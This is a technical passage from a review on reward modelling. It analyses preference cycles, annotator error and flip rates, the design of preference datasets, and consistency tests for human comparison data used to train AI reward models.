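Zhang and colleagues give an example meant to show that cycles occur even when the criterion stays the same. Three responses are supposed to describe an arts centre in Mississippi. A is more accurate than B, "some evaluators" prefer B to C because C describes a different institution, and "others" prefer C to A because C is more thorough. The example doesn't describe any one person who has all three preferences.

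Other papers are more explicit about where the cycles come from. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) both motivate their methods with Condorcet's paradox. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, go further and assume that every annotator follows a single-score model, so all the cycles in their theory come from pooling. They also find that a more detailed representation of the responses can expose more of these cycles. If a reward model represents two of the three responses in a cycle identically, it cannot register the cycle. In experiments on three real data sets and on simulated ones, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

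A cycle in the data can have three sources, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Source | One person's answers to the three pairs | When the same person answers again | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between people | Transitive | The same order returns | Separate scores for each person or group |
| Individual error | Occasionally circular | The circle usually disappears | One ranking or set of scores, with errors |
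| Cyclic preference | Usually circular | The circle usually returns | Vectors fitted to that person |

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. This test helps catch models that have memorised random errors, because doing so does not improve predictions of new answers. But it cannot show whether a persistent cycle comes from one person's preference or from a mix of people who disagree. Condorcet's three voters, drawn at random, produce the same choice probabilities as one person with a cyclic preference who makes errors a third of the time. In both cases a vector model can predict 67% of new answers and a single-score model at most 56%, so the vector model has the same advantage whether everyone or no one has a cyclic preference.

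Better held-out accuracy from a vector model does not show that the pooled judgements contain a cycle. People who share one ranking and make errors at the same rate on every pair also produce log-odds that scores cannot match and vectors can fit better. To detect a cycle, a researcher needs to check whether the fitted probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are all above one half. If the training data has only two responses per prompt, even a cycle found this way among three responses to one prompt is extrapolated from other prompts.

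A more informative test would record who gave each answer. The researcher could compare the vector model with one that fits separate item scores for each annotator. If the separate scores predict new answers just as well, disagreement between annotators is a sufficient explanation. To find cyclic preferences, the researcher would also need the same annotators to judge all three pairs in each triad more than once, and check whether the model predicts which cycles recur.

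### The case for each kind of model

The best argument for keeping cycles in AI training holds even if no individual has cyclic preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that when each annotator has one score per response but the developer sees only anonymous comparisons, the Nash equilibrium still comes as close as any method can to guaranteeing high average satisfaction in the worst case. Someone who cares about disagreement in a population can therefore use these methods without deciding whether Tversky was right that individuals can have cyclic preferences.

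The equilibrium is also less sensitive to duplicates than Bradley–Terry scores are. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. In the running example, these averages are 60% for A, 50% for B and 40% for C. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent that it usually beats. B's average rises to 60% and A's falls to 53%, so B moves into first place although nobody's preferences have changed. In the equilibrium, the two copies share C's 3/7. But near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers, can still change the equilibrium.

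The same theorem is an argument for using a single score. Even when preferences are cyclic, the order it produces has a clear meaning, since it favours responses that do well against a broad range of alternatives. A single score also suits anyone who has to publish a ranking or choose one response, and it does not require randomising between answers.

A single score per sound also needs less data than a vector. If a listener gives 30 answers about twelve sounds, they provide little information for estimating twelve scores, and two-dimensional vectors would require 24 numbers. If most of her contradictions are slips, the extra numbers would mainly describe those slips. For one person, a vector model is worthwhile only if she has answered the same pairs several times and her cycles recur.

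## Reward models trained on inconsistent annotators, and how to collect better comparisons

AI developers rarely have the repeated answers needed to tell whether an annotator's cycles recur. In most of their datasets, a cycle within one annotator's answers could not appear. Her errors change the reward model's scores whether or not they produce a visible contradiction.

### What preference datasets record

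According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an entry in a preference dataset usually consists of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Such an entry doesn't identify the annotator. A dataset can reveal one person's cycle only if it records who made each comparison and contains closed triads, which require at least three responses to the same prompt.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. PRISM and Community Alignment record which annotator gave each answer, but HH-RLHF, which had 115 annotators, does not. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 choices, but each choice only picked the best of four responses, so the three rejected responses were not compared with each other.

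Two other recent datasets have several annotators but only one pair of responses per prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains three to five judgements of each pair, from a pool of more than 6,400 people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three of 16 experts compare two research reports for each query, rotated the experts between queries and kept the majority verdict.

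The closest thing to a suitable dataset is PPAINT, described by Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. In it, 15 experts each compared about half of all possible pairs among 50 Chinese paintings.

| Dataset | What one annotator does | Could her answers form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Chooses between two responses | No, there is only one pair |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Says which of two responses is better, and by how much | No, there is only one pair |
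| Lv and colleagues' reports | Chooses between two reports | No, there is only one pair |
| PRISM | Rates several responses from 1 to 100 | No, the pairs come from ratings |
| Community Alignment | Picks the best of four responses | No, she never compares the other three |
| PPAINT | Compares 612 pairs of paintings | Yes |

A larger dataset does not necessarily help. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million pairs of answers, many of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In those pairs, the preferred answer was posted later than its rival but still has a higher score. The scores combine many people's votes, so the pairs can't be used to measure any individual's consistency.

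### What flipped answers do to the scores

Suppose an annotator would choose A over B with probability *p*, but each answer she records has a probability ε (epsilon) of being the opposite of the one she intended. This flip rate comes on top of the variation that the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for. The dataset then shows A over B with probability

*p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

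With a flip rate of 20%, a 95% preference appears as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 77%.

| True probability | True score gap | Probability in the data | Score gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 79.9% | 1.38 |

The favourite in each pair stays the same as long as the flip rate is below 50%. But the gaps shrink, and the largest shrink most, because flips limit how strong a preference can appear. With a 20% flip rate, for example, no preference can appear stronger than 80%.

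If annotators compare every pair equally often, the flips also leave the fitted order unchanged. Bradley–Terry scores then rank items by total wins, and the flips change every item's average win rate by the same formula.

The ranking is less reliable when annotators compare only some pairs. Suppose they compare only three pairs, and A beats C 99.9% of the time, B beats D 95% of the time, and D beats C 95% of the time. The true scores put A 6.91 points above C and B 5.89 points above C, so A is better than B. If 20% of the labels are flipped, A appears to be 1.38 points above C and B appears to be 2.42 points above C (1.21 + 1.21). The model then ranks B first, even though the majority in every comparison is correct. A reward model relies heavily on such indirect evidence because annotators never compare most of the responses it has to score.

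A developer who knows the flip rate can put the formula above into the training loss, which corrects the gaps if there is enough data. But the rate is hard to know. If A wins 77% of the time, the annotator could have a moderate preference and never slip, or a strong preference and slip often.

Flips also make each answer less informative. When two responses are nearly equal, a flip rate of ε multiplies the better one's lead by 1 − 2ε, so detecting that lead takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%.

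*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 answers differed from their error-free versions. The trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though slightly less clearly. According to the theory, noisy answers require more comparisons. The simulation generated its errors from the Bradley–Terry formula, so they mostly affected close pairs and did not favour any kind of response. Real annotators may make more errors on clear-cut pairs or favour certain kinds of response.

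### When errors depend on the content

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, and this can change the fitted order even when annotators compare every pair equally often. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 93% of the time, as Bradley–Terry scores of 2.6, 2.2 and 0 imply. Annotators record the first two pairs correctly, but A and C are both long technical explanations, and annotators flip 40% of their answers to that pair. A then beats C in only 59% of the recorded answers. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 59 = 119 times and B wins 40 + 90 = 130 times, so the model ranks B above A, even though the majority answer is still correct for every pair.

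Errors that all favour one kind of response can also reverse the majority preference. Suppose an annotator prefers a short, correct response to a long, flawed one 70% of the time when she reads carefully. If she skims 30% of such pairs and picks the longer response each time, she will choose the correct one only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Collecting more answers of the same kind would only make the reward model more likely to score the flawed response higher.

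Wang and colleagues' results show how strongly length can influence a reward model. They tested models on pairs in which one response contained a deliberate error. When both responses were concise, the model trained on their English data preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, it did so only 59.8% of the time. For a model trained on their multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two sets of annotators worked for different companies and judged different prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the English annotators skimmed, liked longer responses or saw longer responses that were in fact better.

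An annotator's judgement of one response can also depend on the other response in the pair. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators assessed whether an AI agent's response leaked private information or left out something relevant. They saw two responses but not the records the agent had used, so they detected omissions in one mostly by finding the missing information in the other. The same response could therefore seem complete in one pair and incomplete in another, which is one way cyclic answers can arise.

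*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate flip probability for each comparison from the content of the two responses. This is more realistic than using a single rate for all comparisons, but with one answer per pair, the method depends heavily on its assumptions about what annotators would choose without errors. If all the annotators favour long responses, their answers alone cannot show whether this is a bias or a preference.

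Published estimates of error have a similar problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that estimated noise in common datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%. The estimates come from Cleanlab, which flags answers that conflict with a model's predictions. A flagged answer may be a slip or an unusual preference, so these figures are not flip rates.

### How accurate a reward model can be

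If annotators are inconsistent, even a perfect reward model will fail to predict some of their answers. Asking annotators to repeat comparisons gives an estimate of how many it will miss.

Let *q* be the probability that an annotator gives her more usual answer to a pair. As before, two independent answers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

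The 68% test–retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives *q* = (1 + √0.36)/2 = 0.8, so a model that always predicted the annotator's usual answer would match 80% of her recorded answers. This is higher than her agreement with herself because either of her two answers can differ from her usual one, while the model's prediction never does.

This calculation assumes the same *q* for every pair. At the other extreme, she might answer 36% of the pairs with complete consistency and toss a coin for the other 64%. Her agreement would again be 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%, but no model could predict more than 68% of her answers. For any mixture of easier and harder pairs, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between 68% and 80%.

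*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" judgements, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% test–retest agreement for such judgements. By the same reasoning, the ceiling on accuracy is between 74% and 85%, so the model could have one to twelve percentage points left to gain. The agreement figure comes from only 46 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 13 points in either direction.

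The ceiling also depends on whether annotators changed their minds or remembered their answers between the two sessions. If they changed their minds over the three days, agreement understates how predictable their original answers were. If they remembered and repeated their first answers, agreement overstates that predictability. Ties also complicate the estimate, because the formula allows only two answers.

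A reward model that makes the same prediction for everyone is also limited by disagreement between people. In *PrivacyAlign*, pairs of annotators agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time. By the same algebra, such a model has a ceiling of 78% to 87%. Disagreement between people and each person's own errors both contribute to the shortfall.

These limits apply to predicting recorded answers, which include mistakes. If the mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, a reward model can identify the better response more often than the annotators who supplied its training data.

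### Repeating pairs and closing triads

Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators for widely used datasets rarely judge the same output twice. They acknowledge that a full set of consistency checks would be expensive, but suggest that even a few repeated judgements could be useful.

Repeating some pairs can take little extra time. In PPAINT, each expert judged 30 pairs a second time, with at least ten other pairs in between. At the experts' median speeds of 21 to 28 seconds per pair, this would take 10 to 14 minutes and add about 5% to the work. The experts' agreement with their own earlier answers ranged from 78.3% to 93.3%.

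Thirty repeats give only a rough estimate for one person, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if her true agreement is 85%. Estimating a group's average takes far fewer repeats per person. If 200 annotators repeat five pairs each, the 1,000 repeats give a margin of about 2.5 points. The repeated pairs should be a random sample of the actual task, because repeating only obvious pairs would make everyone look reliable.

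Getting all three comparisons in a triad from the same person requires more planning. A developer could generate three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and ask one annotator per prompt to judge all three pairs, with other questions in between, for a total of 3,000 comparisons. If annotators have transitive preferences and make errors 10% of the time, about 90 triads will be circular. Repeating only those triads takes 270 more comparisons. About 7 of the 90 circular results should recur if they all came from errors, and about 65 if they all reflected cyclic preferences.

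In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, text comparisons took 79 seconds each on average, and participants earned $12 an hour. At those rates, the 3,270 comparisons would take about 72 hours and cost roughly $860 in wages. At the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang, Milli and colleagues report for Community Alignment, the wages would be between $2,000 and $6,500. The same effort could also have produced more varied data by covering about 3,000 prompts instead of 1,000.

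None of the text datasets in the table contains triads of this kind, so they offer no evidence about how often annotators have cyclic preferences among AI responses.

### Ties, strength and weak preferences

Allowing ties spares annotators from guessing between responses they consider equally good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks (18%) were ties. Ties are still useful for training, because counting a tie as half a win for each response moves the two scores closer together.

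People vary widely in how often they declare ties. In PPAINT, some experts never declared one, while others did so for up to 25.7% of pairs. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality, though some of these experts may have needed to see a clearer difference before calling one painting better.

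Asking annotators how much better one response is gives more information than asking only which is better. Wang and colleagues use this information in training by giving more weight to stronger preferences, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". But this brings back some of the difficulties of rating scales. Annotators for the multilingual data expressed weaker preferences than those for the other data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies managing the annotators may have encouraged different habits, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

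Graded answers can make some errors less harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who misjudge the strength of a preference by one level and those who give an arbitrary answer. On a seven-point scale with a tie in the middle, a one-level mistake can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, while an arbitrary answer falls on the wrong side of the tie three times in seven.

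Response time is a possible substitute for a strength scale, because people often decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. Comparing times only within one annotator prevents a slow reader from appearing to have weak preferences. In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as much data. But the simulated annotators were designed to be faster on clear choices, whereas real response times also depend on how long the texts are. To use the method, a developer has to record response times and annotator identities.

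Some developers discard weak preferences altogether. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 "much better" judgements, because the others stayed the same less often when the comparisons were repeated. This removed 382 slight preferences as well as the ties.

The quantity (1 − 2ε)² from the sample-size calculation measures how much information an answer contains. When errors are equally likely on every pair, it equals 2 × agreement − 1, which is 0.48 for the "much better" answers (73.9% agreement) and 0.17 for the "slightly better" answers (58.6%). By this measure, a slight preference contains about a third as much information as a strong one, and the 382 discarded slight preferences contained as much as roughly 140 strong ones. Giving them less weight instead of discarding them would have preserved that information. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on a retest of only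 29 slight preferences.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that removing ambiguous examples may be necessary, because noisier comparisons led to worse choices by the trained model in its simulations. Lv and colleagues instead paired the two best reports for each query, because a model learns little about fine distinctions from an obvious comparison. Ambiguous pairs produce more errors, but a reward model trained without them cannot learn how close two good responses are.

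### More annotators, weights and soft labels

Several people, rather than one, can judge each pair. If three annotators share the same preference and each makes errors 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues found that one person's ratings had poor reliability as a measure of the group's view, while the average of three or four people had moderate reliability and the average of nine had close to good reliability. Nine judgements at 79 seconds each take about 12 minutes per pair, so a fixed budget would cover far fewer prompts.

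A majority vote also discards information, because it treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous verdict. Soft labels keep the split, so if three of four annotators prefer A, the training target is a 75% probability that A wins. This method needs at least two independent judgements per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses it, and notes that one of its source datasets originally had only one judgement for most comparisons. With the usual training loss, a soft label has the same effect as training on all four answers separately, so a developer who has kept every answer already has this information.

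A soft label pooled across annotators mixes disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty. To get a soft label for a single annotator, a developer would need to have her judge the same pair several times.

Wang and colleagues reduce disagreement by keeping only the three answers that agree most with each other, and they discard the pair if even those differ too much. This protects the data from careless annotators, but it also removes answers from people with unusual preferences and makes the remaining answers look more reliable than the annotators were. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar answers would give perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement (0.89, where 1 is perfect) and attribute it partly to this filtering.

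Developers can also give some annotators more weight than others. The model by Aczel and colleagues weights annotators by their agreement with the shared scores, whereas *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses each person's consistency with their own earlier answers. Participants chose suitable actions for a robot, repeated 20 of the 1,800 scenarios, and received a weight equal to the share of actions they judged the same way twice. This does not penalise people for disagreeing with the group, but it still gives considerable weight to those who guess. A person who tossed a coin for every action would get a weight of about 0.5, and someone who selected every action would get the maximum of 1. Using 2 × agreement − 1 as the weight would reduce the coin tosser's weight to about zero but leave the other person's at 1.

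Weighting annotators by consistency can change whose values the reward model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Their measure of consistency is open to question, and they say nobody yet knows whether filtering by it improves reward models. They also found that annotators' backgrounds and attitudes explained little of the difference in consistency, so a developer could not use these to select consistent people in advance.

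### Transitivity as a screening test

Counting an annotator's cycles looks like a convenient quality check, because it requires neither correct answers nor other people's opinions. Zhao and colleagues used this check in PPAINT. The share of triads that violated transitivity ranged from 0.10% to 4.47% across experts, far below what guessing would produce, and the researchers excluded nobody.

An expert who compares half the pairs among 50 paintings closes about 2,400 triads, enough for the test to easily separate careful experts from people clicking at random. With only about 20, as in the sound experiment, the results of careful people and guessers would often overlap.

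Even in PPAINT, the experts looked more consistent when measured by cycles than by repeated answers. If the error rate were the same for every pair, the share of repeated pairs with a changed answer would be exactly twice the share of circular triads. The experts changed 6.7% to 21.7% of their repeated answers, so 3.4% to 10.9% of triads should have been circular. The actual shares were much lower, probably because most changes involved similar paintings, where an error creates few cycles. Ties may also have contributed, because a change from a win to a tie counts as a different answer but does not reverse a preference.

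The test is unfair to careful annotators who receive hard pairs. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula when comparing twelve responses will have about 1.6% circular triads if adjacent scores are one point apart, but nearly 10% if they are 0.4 apart. With a cut-off of 5%, she would pass or fail depending on which responses she received.

Annotators who follow a crude rule can easily pass consistency tests. Someone who always picks the longer response never produces a cycle, since length puts the responses in order, and she also gives the same answer when a pair is repeated. The next table compares her with other annotators on three tests. It assumes that the responses appear in random order, that repeated pairs appear with their positions swapped, and that careful annotators make errors 10% of the time on pairs with a clear favourite.

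| Annotator | Circular triads | Same answer on a repeat | Picks a short correct response over a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with clear preferences | 9% | 82% | 90% |
| Careful, but the responses are equally good | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Careful, with a cyclic preference in each triad | 73% | 82% | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 25% | 0% | 50% |
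| Always picks the longer response | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If annotators are ranked only by transitivity, the person who always picks the longer response is the best in the table, and the careful person with a cyclic preference is the worst. The first two tests cannot distinguish a careful person comparing equally good responses from someone tossing a coin. The test in the last column can, but it requires pairs with a known correct answer, which are available for facts and code but rarely for matters of taste.

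Consistency tests also miss differences in how people understand the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while the developer may have meant something broader. Her answers could still be transitive and stable. Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal such differences. Wang and colleagues required one or two sentences with every judgement, and 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment include an explanation. If an annotator's reasons mention only length, or if she praises brevity in one answer and thoroughness in the next, a developer can see what her choices depend on before a cycle appears.
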